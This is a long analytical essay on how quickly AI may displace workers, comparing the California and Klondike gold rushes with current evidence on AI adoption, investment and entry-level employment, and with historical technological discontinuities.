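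In January 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect "a war of extermination" (Johnston-Dodds 2002, *California and the Indian Wars*). Between 1851 and 1859 the legislature passed 27 laws that helped pay for what it called "Expeditions against the Indians". Claims for these expeditions came to $1,293,179.20. According to Blakemore, Madley estimates that the state spent about $1.7 million in total. Even $1.7 million was only about 2% of the value of the gold that miners dug in 1852.

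The money probably did more harm than the militia's killings alone suggest. Vigilantes committed about two-thirds of the killings in the minimum count, and Truthout argues that the state encouraged them by showing that it would reward killers rather than punish them.

Federal officials tried another approach, negotiating 18 treaties in 1851 and 1852 that would have reserved about 7.5 million acres for native people. The state legislature mostly opposed ratification, the US Senate ratified none of the treaties, and the government kept them secret until 1905.

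Native Californians lost their position even though many of them joined the rush. Colonel Richard Mason, the military governor, thought more than half of the miners he found in the summer of 1848 were native, and ranchers had depended on native workers for years. But the newcomers soon outnumbered them, drove many off the goldfields and wrote laws they had no vote on. A worker who hopes to keep her job by learning to use AI faces a milder version of the same problem, since skill alone won't help if she has no say in how others divide the gains.

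### Why so many came so soon

A miner who found an ounce of gold knew roughly what it was worth and that someone would buy it, whereas the inventor of a new kind of plough has to persuade farmers to try it. Marshall's find was also easy to copy, because in the early months people scooped gold out of streams with pans and could learn how by watching a neighbour.

The journey was the main expense. Passage by way of Panama cost $100 to $300, several months' pay for a labourer, and equipping an overland trip cost about as much. Panama was the quickest route for most easterners, at six to eight weeks, while the voyage round Cape Horn took three to eight months. But the ships and trails already existed. Young men also had fewer ties than most people, and men aged 15 to 40 made up 77% of the people counted in California's 1850 census.

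Margo measured how strongly they responded to high wages. He took the growth in California's share of the country's young men and divided it by the growth in Californian wages relative to those elsewhere, both in logarithms. From early 1848 to the end of that year, the result was

0.264 / 1.123 ≈ 0.24.

So California's share of young men had grown by only about a quarter of 1% for each 1% rise in relative wages. By 1852 the figure was 2.6%. When companies built the Alaska oil pipeline in the 1970s, the number of construction workers grew by nearly 6% for each 1% rise in pay over three and a half years. Pipeline workers could fly in and knew what they would earn. The gold rush was fast for its time, but uncertainty slowed it considerably, and so did distance, which would hardly slow AI software.

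Miners were also subject to very little law. On 12 February 1848 Mason abolished the Mexican rules on mining claims to protect landowners from prospectors. He seems not to have heard about the gold, and he had neither the authority nor the staff to replace the rules. Congress had tried leasing mineral land in the Midwest, but the government gave up in 1846 because so many smelters there evaded payment. Gold seekers therefore expected to keep whatever they found.

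This freedom depended on events before the gold rush. Spain and then Mexico had been colonising the coast since 1769, and the US Navy had occupied California's usable ports by the middle of 1846. A forecaster who measures the change from Marshall's discovery of gold leaves out the conquest that allowed Americans to treat the land as theirs.

### Rules, machines and railways

For some months, miners dug wherever they liked. As the diggings filled up in 1849, they began to accept that a man could claim a piece of ground, and that a tool left in a hole meant he was still working there. Soon they held meetings to write codes for each mining district.

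Clay and Wright examined 52 mining district codes from 1850 to 1852. All of them limited the size of a claim, and 42 required the holder to keep working it, but only four defined when he had abandoned it. Clay and Wright think the codes were mainly a way of managing turnover, whereas earlier scholars saw them as agreements to protect property. Most claims turned out to be poor, and miners wanted to move on to better ones, so they let anyone take over, or "jump", a claim whose holder had stopped work. Men without claims could vote at most meetings, which gave them a way to keep the early arrivals from holding the whole district indefinitely.

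Miners produced workable rules within about two years, but only for dividing the gold among themselves. Eight of the 52 codes restricted foreign miners, and in April 1850 the legislature imposed a licence fee of $20 a month on them. It repealed the fee the next year after merchants and newspaper editors objected, then brought back a lower one in 1852. California legislated for the forced labour of native people in 1850, but Congress passed no mining law until 1866.

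Mining methods changed quickly at first. One man could work a pan, but by late 1848 some miners were using a rocker, a box that let three or four men wash more gravel together. The long tom, a larger version with a constant stream of water, arrived in the winter of 1849–50, and the sluice, an open trough that trapped finer particles, followed within a year. Miners needed these improvements because the easy gold near the first discoveries was gone by the second half of 1849.

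The next stage of mining needed investors. From the late 1850s, hydraulic mining companies washed away hillsides with jets of water, doing great environmental damage. Other companies sank shafts into quartz and built mills to crush the rock. A newcomer with a shovel could not compete with these companies, though he could work for them. The number of miners per 1,000 Californians fell from 624 in 1850 to 217 in 1860.

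Statehood came unusually fast. Californians wrote a constitution in 1849, skipped the usual period as a territory, and joined the Union on 9 September 1850. By then wages were well below their peak. Transport changed more slowly. The railway across Panama did not open until 1855, and travellers could not cross the United States to California by train until 1869. The long decline in the state's gold output that followed the rush had ended in 1865.

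In 1860 a labourer's pay in California still bought nearly four times as much as in 1847. This surprised Margo, who expected wages to return to their old level after the rush because it was a temporary shock. He attributes the lasting rise to slower changes, as people discovered how good the farmland was and investors followed them. Manufacturing capital per person grew about thirteenfold during the 1850s, from almost nothing. California had gone from being a poor part of the Mexican economy to being part of the high-wage economy of the northern United States. That change took about a decade and was bigger than the rush itself.

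### What the miners earned

*Migrating to Riches* (Clay and Jones, 2008) used census records from 1850 and 1852 and found that migrants who became miners generally gained little or nothing, while those who did other work gained a lot. According to the Oakland Museum of California, the average miner's daily find fell from $20 to $8 by 1851, and miners spent much of that on supplies in places where one egg could cost fifty cents.

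Open access to the gold helps to explain this. Suppose a stream yields $1,000 of gold a day, however many people dig there, and a man could earn $5 a day elsewhere. If 100 miners share the stream, each makes $10. Others hear about it and come until there are

1,000 / 5 = 200 miners,

each making $5. The second hundred have added no gold, and nobody is better off than if he had stayed away. Real miners did find more gold as their numbers grew, but the same pressure held down their earnings. A storekeeper gained from every new arrival, even one who never found anything.

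That is only an average, and the few who struck it rich were the ones other people heard about. The rush still had value, because the early crowds trained prospectors who later found silver in Nevada and copper in Montana. Clay and Wright show that American mining kept growing for the rest of the century.

### The Klondike

The rush to the Klondike, in north-western Canada, began with the same delay and crowding. Prospectors found gold there in August 1896, but the news reached Seattle and San Francisco only in July 1897, when the first successful miners came back by ship. Perhaps 100,000 people set out and fewer than half arrived, mostly in 1898, after earlier miners had claimed the richest creeks.

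Canadian law in the Klondike was much stronger than California's had been. The North-West Mounted Police turned back travellers who hadn't brought about a year's food, and officials registered claims and collected a royalty on the gold. People still came, so although weak law had made the Californian rush cheaper to join, a gold rush could evidently happen under stronger law.

The Klondike rush also displaced native people. Within about a year of the discovery, the Tr'ondëk Hwëch'in had moved a few miles downstream from their fishing camp where the Klondike joins the Yukon River, as miners took over the area. But no campaign of killing like California's followed. One comparison can't prove that the police were the reason, because far fewer native people lived there and most of the miners soon left. It does show that a gold rush doesn't always lead to extermination.

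The Klondike gold rush did not produce a lasting boom either. Margo notes that it did not turn southern Alaska, which many of the miners passed through, into another California. In the Yukon, the Canadian census counted about 27,000 people in 1901 and about 8,500 in 1911. The territory had little farmland to keep people there once the best gold was gone.

### Settlers and prospectors

People use "AI gold rush" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, AI systems are the settlers, and today's workers are the residents they displace. In the second, AI companies and their investors are the prospectors, and the gold is the profit they hope to make.

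As the first comparison shows, residents can lose their position without adopting anything. But California's settlers also controlled the legislature, the courts and the militia, while the residents could not vote. Office workers can vote, sue and own shares. For AI to displace them as ruthlessly, they would first have to lose much of that influence or fail to use it. Someone who relies on this analogy needs to explain how that would happen, and the speed at which settlers set up camps doesn't explain it.

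The settlers also had little need for native people as customers, because they sold gold to the outside world, bought food from it, and traded with one another. AI companies sell computing to each other on a huge scale, but ordinary people keep some bargaining power as long as the companies also depend on them as customers.

The second comparison has better evidence, at least for the rush itself. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported in July 2026 in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Much of this money is going into data centres for AI, but the totals also include other spending,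 such as Amazon's warehouses.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, is doing well from the AI boom, as storekeepers did from the gold rush. It took in $96.2 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $89 billion of that, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. This resembles Clay and Jones's finding about nonminers, but it's too early to say whether Nvidia's customers will do as badly as the average miner.

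Building frontier AI looks more like the hydraulic mining of the late 1850s than like panning for gold, which one person could do with little equipment. Hydraulic mining needed investors, engineers and a water supply before it produced anything, and AI developers need chips and electricity. The most advanced chips come largely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published in September, lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

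A company can use only as many chips as it can power. If it owns *N* chips, has *P* kilowatts available, and needs *p* kilowatts to run and cool each chip, the number it can use is

the smaller of *N* and *P*/*p*.

Suppose a company buys a million chips that need 1.4 kilowatts each. With 946 megawatts, it can run about 676,000 of them. The other 324,000 are included in the spending figures but can't run until there is more power, and a power station or transmission line can take longer to build than the data centre.

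Even when chips are running, useful work may not increase in proportion to their number. Between 1850 and 1852 California's population nearly tripled, while gold output doubled. By 1855 output had fallen by about a third, although people were still arriving. AI has no fixed stock to exhaust, so its output need not follow that pattern. But several companies can spend billions pursuing the same customers, just as 200 miners can work a stream that has enough gold for 100. A 77% rise in spending therefore shows how much these companies hope to earn, but it is weak evidence of how many accountants will lose their jobs.

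Job losses from AI might also outlast the spending on it. In California, wages peaked in 1849 and gold output in 1852, but the militia expeditions continued until 1861, and vigilantes and soldiers were still killing native people in the early 1870s. If investors lost confidence in AI next year, employers could go on using the data centres and trained models that already existed, perhaps at lower prices.

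## Does AI in 2026 spread like a tool or replace people directly?

Conquerors, migrants and miners displaced people without needing them to adopt anything. AI can displace workers in the same way only if someone else can use it without their involvement, as when an employer gives a bookkeeper's accounts to an AI. Most of the evidence from 2026 shows people using AI to help with their own jobs. But there are signs of replacement among the youngest workers, and AI seems to be taking over work fastest inside the companies that build it.

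### Four stages and their delays

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal as electricity was normal. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They divide the process into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Companies turn the methods into products. People and firms adopt the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each stage has its own delay, so a sudden advance in a laboratory can't produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

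Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes are harmful. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, needed only hours, because it could lose any number of games without harming anyone. Driverless cars improved in a similar way, with each version collecting data for the next, but this took more than two decades because a crash can kill someone. Office work has a milder version of the problem, since much of what an experienced clerk knows is not written down, and an AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

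Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical methods several decades old. To show why caution makes sense, they cite a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in tests by its maker, the American hospital software company Epic, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

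Even where nobody's life is at risk, trying a product is much easier than reorganising work around it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 conference speech, published in his and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He says the last stage, in which organisations adapt, takes decades and has barely begun, even among programmers. He also thinks unreliability keeps AI working as an assistant. A firm could safely give seven kinds of task to an AI that handles those perfectly and fails at three others, but if the AI might fail unpredictably at three attempts in ten, whatever the task, somebody has to check everything. His team tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years, and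 found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

### The boldest users

Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, replied to the original essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of studying the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can already open ChatGPT on their phones. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also argues that AI needs little integration because people already know how to work with an assistant, so a lawyer can ask AI what she would ask a paralegal.

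The two sides also disagree about why driverless cars took so long. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the AI Futures Project blames the cars' slow progress on how much data today's AI needs, and expects that need to shrink. If that is right, one of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from a limitation of current AI and may not apply to later systems. The argument works less well against their point about unwritten knowledge, because companies would still have to let even a fast-learning AI into the workplace to pick that knowledge up.

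Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that figures like the one for doctors mix serious uses with trivial ones. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as using AI. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures are so far apart that the two surveys probably measured different things, and both surveys are too old to show how doctors use the AI of 2026.

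The newsletter also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year before GPT-5 came out, yet fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost any on record. Revenue is better evidence of use than the number of people with an account, because customers tend to stop paying for things they don't use. But it doesn't show whether they are paying for AI to help workers or to replace them.

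The AI Futures Project also argues that even if most offices are slow to adopt AI, three groups matter far more than the rest: the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces. Similarly, the German army needed engines in only about a quarter of its divisions to defeat Poland in 1939. A laboratory can use AI to speed up its own research without having to persuade outside customers. For the other two groups, the AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. But these figures are weak evidence that AI influences what governments do, because an official who uses AI to shorten a memo hasn't given it any power.

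Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI doesn't remove obstacles outside the laboratory. A new medicine needs clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years however clever its designer. In a footnote they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Their answer is strong for clinical trials, because patients' bodies take time to respond, but weaker for a purchasing committee, which might decide in a week if a competitor had just halved its prices.

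In the LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology*, oliviahelens thinks *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about the job market of 2035, but rejects the conclusion that gradual effects make AI the same sort of thing as earlier technologies. For forecasting, a slow start is not enough to put AI in the same reference class as electricity, because a technology that begins as an assistant and later replaces people would also start slowly.

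### Can AI install itself?

Scott Alexander, who also contributes to the AI Futures Project, falls between the two camps. In a June 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 25% chance of a diffusion gap under three years and a 50% chance of one under ten. He started from the personal computer, which he thinks took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most of them. He halved that figure because early AI has spread faster than the computer did by nearly every measure he considered.

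He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In the scenario he considers most likely, this AI arrives in 2031, three years before his 50% date, and has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten took the 25% for 2027 as a prediction that office employment could collapse by the end of that year, and offered to bet against it. Others pointed out that the forecast needs both steps. If the two chances are independent, the probability that AI is doing half of knowledge work by 2030 is only

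0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6%.

They probably aren't independent. If AI arrived early because it had become good at improving itself, it might also be good at fitting itself into companies, so the combined chance should be somewhat higher. Another reader doubted that employment would fall even then. If AI did 90% of today's work and total output rose tenfold, the remaining 10% would be as large as all the work that exists now.

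Alexander's main reason to expect a short gap is that AI could supply the labour of its own integration. Suppose people working alone would need *T*₀ years to fit AI into the economy. If AI can do a share *f* of that work, and does it *k* times as fast, the job takes

*T* = *T*₀ × ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) years.

Programmers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when they can speed up only part of it. In the table, *T*₀ is 30 years, about as long as electric motors took to spread through American factories.

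| Share of the work AI can do | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15.2 years | 15 years |
| 80% | 8.4 years | 6.2 years | 6 years |
| 95% | 4.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 99% | 3.3 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |

At 80%, replacing an AI that is 100 times as fast as people with an infinitely fast one saves about three months. Raising the share from 80% to 99% saves more than five years. Knowing what AI can't do or isn't allowed to do is therefore much more useful for predicting the speed of the transition than knowing how quickly AI works.

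The formula also converts the gaps in Alexander's estimates into the share of integration work that AI does. If integration would take 20 years without AI, as it did for the computer, and AI works 100 times as fast as people, a ten-year gap means that AI does about half of the work, and a three-year gap means that it does about 86%. Alexander attributes most of the chance of a gap longer than three years, and nearly all the chance of one longer than ten, to regulation, which is work that AI can't take over unless governments let it.

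In the formula, the human part and the AI part happen one after the other, but in practice they can overlap. A hospital's lawyers can read the contract while the AI connects the patient records, which would shorten the total time. The human part can also grow. Narayanan thinks this is happening in software, where faster coding leaves people with more to plan and check.

Some firms may avoid most of the integration. According to *AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), AI reduces the size a company needs to compete in many markets, which helps start-ups. Three accountants who set up a firm around AI have no old systems to convert. They are roughly like the settlers who built their own town, although they still have to attract clients. If many such firms succeed, staff at older firms could lose their jobs before their own employers have adopted much AI.

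### What firms and programmers have gained so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). On the logistic S-curve, the speed of adoption is

*r* = (ln(0.22/0.78) − ln(0.18/0.82)) / 0.667 ≈ 0.38 a year.

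At that speed, AI would take about 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of firms, compared with 31 years for factory motors, and would reach half of firms around the start of 2030. Rounding in the published percentages alone could make the 12 years anything from 10 to 15. The survey also counts a plumber who drafts one email with a chatbot the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department. It therefore shows that firms are adopting AI faster than they adopted motors, but not whether AI is helping their staff or replacing them.

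Programmers are a better test, because they adopted AI early. Narayanan divides their work into deciding what to build, writing and fixing the code, and delivering a product they can take responsibility for. AI speeds up the coding, which he puts at "maybe one-third" of the work. If he is right, even an AI that coded instantly would leave the other two-thirds unchanged, so a programmer's output could rise by at most half.

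The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared how much code people produced with how much software they finished. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). These figures fit Narayanan's rough one-third surprisingly well. A rise of 180% means working 2.8 times as fast. If that applies to a third of the job, the whole job takes

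2/3 + (1/3)/2.8 ≈ 0.79

of the time it took before, and output rises by about 27%. The match may be partly luck, since 180% is the top of a range. Still, a large gain in one task and a small gain in finished work is what we would expect from a complement. The programmers got quicker at writing code, and the other parts of the job held them back.

Narayanan gives more examples of AI working as a complement. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be almost extinct within five years, but hospitals now employ more radiologists, who use AI willingly. When Narayanan and his colleagues looked at layoffs that software companies had blamed on AI, they found that every company was also under financial pressure. He also cites cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. The number of tellers later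 fell as customers moved to online banking, so the jobs that one technology creates can still be lost to a later one.

His evidence on translators is harder to interpret. In the 2026 speech he says their employment has stayed roughly stable, even though AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. The 2025 essay named translators among the few occupations that had already suffered substantial job losses. Both could be true if agencies kept their salaried staff and sent less work to freelancers, whom employment figures can miss. Better data on translators is needed because translation would be one of the easiest jobs for a customer to give directly to a machine.

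### Fewer first jobs

The best evidence of replacement concerns people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford track American employment using records from ADP, a large payroll company. They sort jobs by how many of their tasks AI could do, then compare workers of different ages. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

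That doesn't mean that a fifth of young people in these jobs were dismissed. If employment in sheltered jobs grew by 10% while employment in exposed jobs fell by 11%, the gap would be

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%.

In the first version of the study, from 2025, young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks, and not in those where it mostly helps people do them. So AI seems to have replaced workers in some jobs and been a tool for them in others.

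The International Center for Law & Economics reached a similar conclusion from its review of the research in February 2026. Where AI had affected employment, it had mostly affected junior staff in highly exposed occupations, while senior employment was largely stable. Firms had adjusted more by reassigning tasks than by dismissing people. For example, one reader of Astral Codex Ten said his company no longer hires junior engineers but will probably keep the ones it has, because firing people is so unpleasant. German employers near the Czech border reacted to commuters in much the same way, by reducing hiring more than by dismissing workers.

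Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns against reading too much into such patterns. The jobs most exposed to AI also differ from others in how much firms over-hired for them during the pandemic, how easily they can be done from home, how much tariffs affect them and how much they depend on immigrants. Any of these could have changed employment in recent years. The results can also depend on which measure of exposure researchers use.

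Comparing age groups helps rule out some of these explanations, but not over-hiring. A company that hired too many programmers in 2021 would probably stop recruiting graduates before it dismissed experienced staff, which would produce the same gap between young and old. It is harder to explain by over-hiring why occupations where AI automates work differ from those where it assists workers, unless firms happened to over-hire mainly in the occupations being automated. On balance, the evidence suggests that AI has replaced some entry-level workers, though the effect is probably smaller than the full 19%.

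For the people affected, this resembles the sudden episodes. A graduate who can't find a first job has been displaced without adopting AI herself, and learning to use it may not help her if the employer wanted fewer juniors altogether. But the change has taken several years and, according to the title of the August study, has happened without widespread displacement.

### Inside the laboratories

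The AI Futures Project's argument depends heavily on what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publishes a measure of this. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

On the same S-curve, a rise from 1% to 26% in six months gives

*r* = (ln(0.26/0.74) − ln(0.01/0.99)) / 0.5 ≈ 7.1 a year,

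which is nearly 20 times the speed in the Census survey. If it continued, the share would go from 10% to 90% in about seven months. This is strong support for the claim that laboratories adopt AI much faster than other firms, even if the true figure is only half as large. They have few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The staff are experts, the work is already on computers, and nobody has to approve a purchase.

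But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it has a commercial interest in impressive results. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. The index also measures work rather than jobs, so it could rise while the company hired more researchers. In that sense, Claude substitutes for part of what researchers used to do but may still complement the researchers themselves.

Leading a project is also easier than leading it well. Narayanan described a test of this in which an AI gets a research problem whose solution is unpublished, and the people who solved it judge the AI's answer. Kirgis and colleagues ran such a test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The AI did all the engineering on two problems, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that AI lacks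 judgement about what a result means, which would make *f* smaller than the quantity of work AI can produce.

### When displacement outruns retraining

Speed also affects how much harm displacement does. In the model in *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), two economies end up automating the same jobs, but the one that automates faster does more lasting damage to its workers.

Displacement in the model follows the S-curve. If a share *i* of workers will eventually lose their jobs to machines, and *r* is the speed of adoption, the number displaced each year peaks at

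*i* × *r* / 4.

Suppose the share is 20% in a workforce of 170 million, about the size of America's, for a total of 34 million people. If adoption takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90%, the peak is about 1.2 million people a year. If it takes three years, the peak is about 12 million a year.

Displaced workers then either retrain for work that machines can't do or give up looking for good. If a fraction ρ of them retrains each year and a fraction μ gives up, the share who eventually leave the workforce is

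μ / (ρ + μ).

If displaced workers find new jobs at a hypothetical rate of 50% and give up looking at a rate of 5%, about 9% of them leave the workforce. If the rate of giving up rises to 25%, a third of them leave. In the example above, that would raise the number who leave from about 3 million to 11 million.

Fast adoption makes people more likely to give up, for two reasons. More people need retraining than the training system can handle, which makes staying in it more tiresome and expensive. Those who do retrain then compete for the remaining kinds of work and push down its pay, so the reward for waiting is smaller. In the long run the effect on pay reverses, because so many people have left that the remaining workers are scarce. Their wages end up higher than they would have been under slow adoption, which makes the fast transition look better if wages are the only measure.

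Levy Yeyati concludes that firms left to themselves adopt AI too quickly, because a firm that replaces a clerk doesn't bear the harm of lengthening the queue for everyone else. Better retraining raises the best speed of adoption, since a system that can handle more people can cope with faster change, so he doesn't conclude that governments should simply slow AI down.

The conclusion depends on some pessimistic assumptions. In the model, people who give up never come back, though in reality some return when jobs are plentiful. The main version has no new kinds of work. It also leaves out the pay rises that higher output might bring, and Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this makes the case for intervention look stronger than it is. But he has some evidence for the central mechanism. American districts that competed with Chinese imports lost jobs and wages for more than a decade, and many of the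 people there left the workforce.

Levy Yeyati's historical comparison is less convincing. When Henry Ford reorganised his Highland Park factory around the moving assembly line in 1913 and 1914, output per worker tripled within eighteen months and annual staff turnover reached 370%. Levy Yeyati treats this as displacement that came too fast for Detroit. But much of the turnover came from men who quit because they hated the work, and Ford more than doubled their pay to keep them. The episode is better evidence about adaptation, since it shows that a determined company can reorganise its work in a year and a half, even if a whole economy takes decades.

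Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues reach a much more hopeful result in *Labor, Despite AI*, with a different model, in which AI and workers are strong complements. In their simulations, long-run unemployment stayed below 6.5% even when they cut the cost of adopting AI by 90% or made nine times as much work open to it. Workers retrain, and they remain useful partly because they produce the data that AI needs.

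The two results conflict less than they seem. The unemployment rate counts jobless people only if they are looking for work, so it would not include the workers who stop looking in Levy Yeyati's model. The AI in the hopeful model also improves over 20 years, which gives a 45-year-old clerk time to retrain or retire. She would not have time for either if the same change took three years.

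## How common are sudden changes when the cases are not hand-picked?

People cite Poland, Mexico and the California gold rush in arguments about AI because those changes were sudden. Choosing cases for this reason is called selection on the outcome, and we can't use cases chosen this way to estimate how common sudden changes are. For that we also need to count the invasions, migrations and gold rushes that didn't bring sudden change, just as we need to know how many people bought lottery tickets to estimate the chance of winning.

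### Three cases out of five hundred

Suppose history holds 500 comparable encounters between an established group and a newcomer, and only 1% of them ended in sudden displacement. The chance that history contains at least three such cases is 100% minus the chances of none, one and two:

1 − (0.99^500 + 500 × 0.01 × 0.99^499 + 124,750 × 0.01² × 0.99^498) ≈ 88%.

If 20% of encounters ended that way, there would be about 100 cases to choose from, and the chance of at least three would be nearly 100%. Someone who searches the whole of history for three examples will therefore probably find them whichever rate is true. Finding them favours the higher rate by a factor of only

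1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.14.

A reader who first thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at about 53%. If she had instead drawn three encounters at random and all had been sudden, the evidence would favour the higher rate by a factor of (0.20 / 0.01)³, or 8,000.

The size of the pool also matters. With 100 encounters and a rate of 1%, the chance of at least three sudden cases is about 8%, so finding at least three favours the higher rate by a factor of about 13. This helps Kokotajlo's defence of his conquistador examples, which come from one corner of Europe within a few decades. It helps less if Europeans launched many more expeditions in those decades than he considered.

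Three hand-picked cases are enough to show that sudden displacement can happen, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate whether it happens one time in five or one time in a hundred.

### Ninety suggestions and thirty-eight trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is a more systematic search for sudden changes. A small research group, including Kokotajlo, expanded it until 2020. The group wanted to know how often technological progress has a discontinuity, a jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate.

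AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions for cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on its website, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers then looked for data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to syphilis deaths.

To measure a jump, they calculated

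(new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since the last value.

If a trend stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later, the jump is

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years.

Because of the subtraction, a century's worth of progress in one step doesn't count as a jump if it follows a century of standstill. The researchers recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departed from it.

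Of the 88 jumps found that were equal to more than ten years' progress, 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
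| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
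| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper limit on the rate for technology in general. It also notes that some trends cover short periods and may have had jumps that the data miss. The researchers expect many small errors, since they kept finding and correcting them.

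Nuño Sempere, who had independently checked some of the group's work, later tried to estimate the rate from a less selective list. He went through 50 technologies and judged that 12, or 24%, had probably involved a big discontinuity. He relied on quick judgements and used a looser standard, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, jumps in technology do not seem to be very rare.

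*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reached a similar view. Katja Grace, who led the project, wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. On average, about 14% of a trend's total progress came in large, robust jumps, and the rest came in smaller or less clear steps.

The group's 16 "product features", such as a ship's size, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 measures had 0.7. Four of the ten events in the table concern records for speed across the Atlantic, which include a machine only once it can make the crossing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross the ocean. By 1919, when aeroplanes had the range, they were about four times as fast as the liners, so years of gradual improvement entered the Atlantic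 record on one day.

AI could cross such a threshold in the workplace, for example if an AI bookkeeper became reliable enough that nobody had to check its accounts.

### A faster machine and a lost job

The study measured technical performance, so it can't show how often people lost their work, land or power. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and nobody built a bigger one for about forty years, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could shell a city from 75 miles away, but its shells carried a small payload and it was too inaccurate to hit any target smaller than a city.

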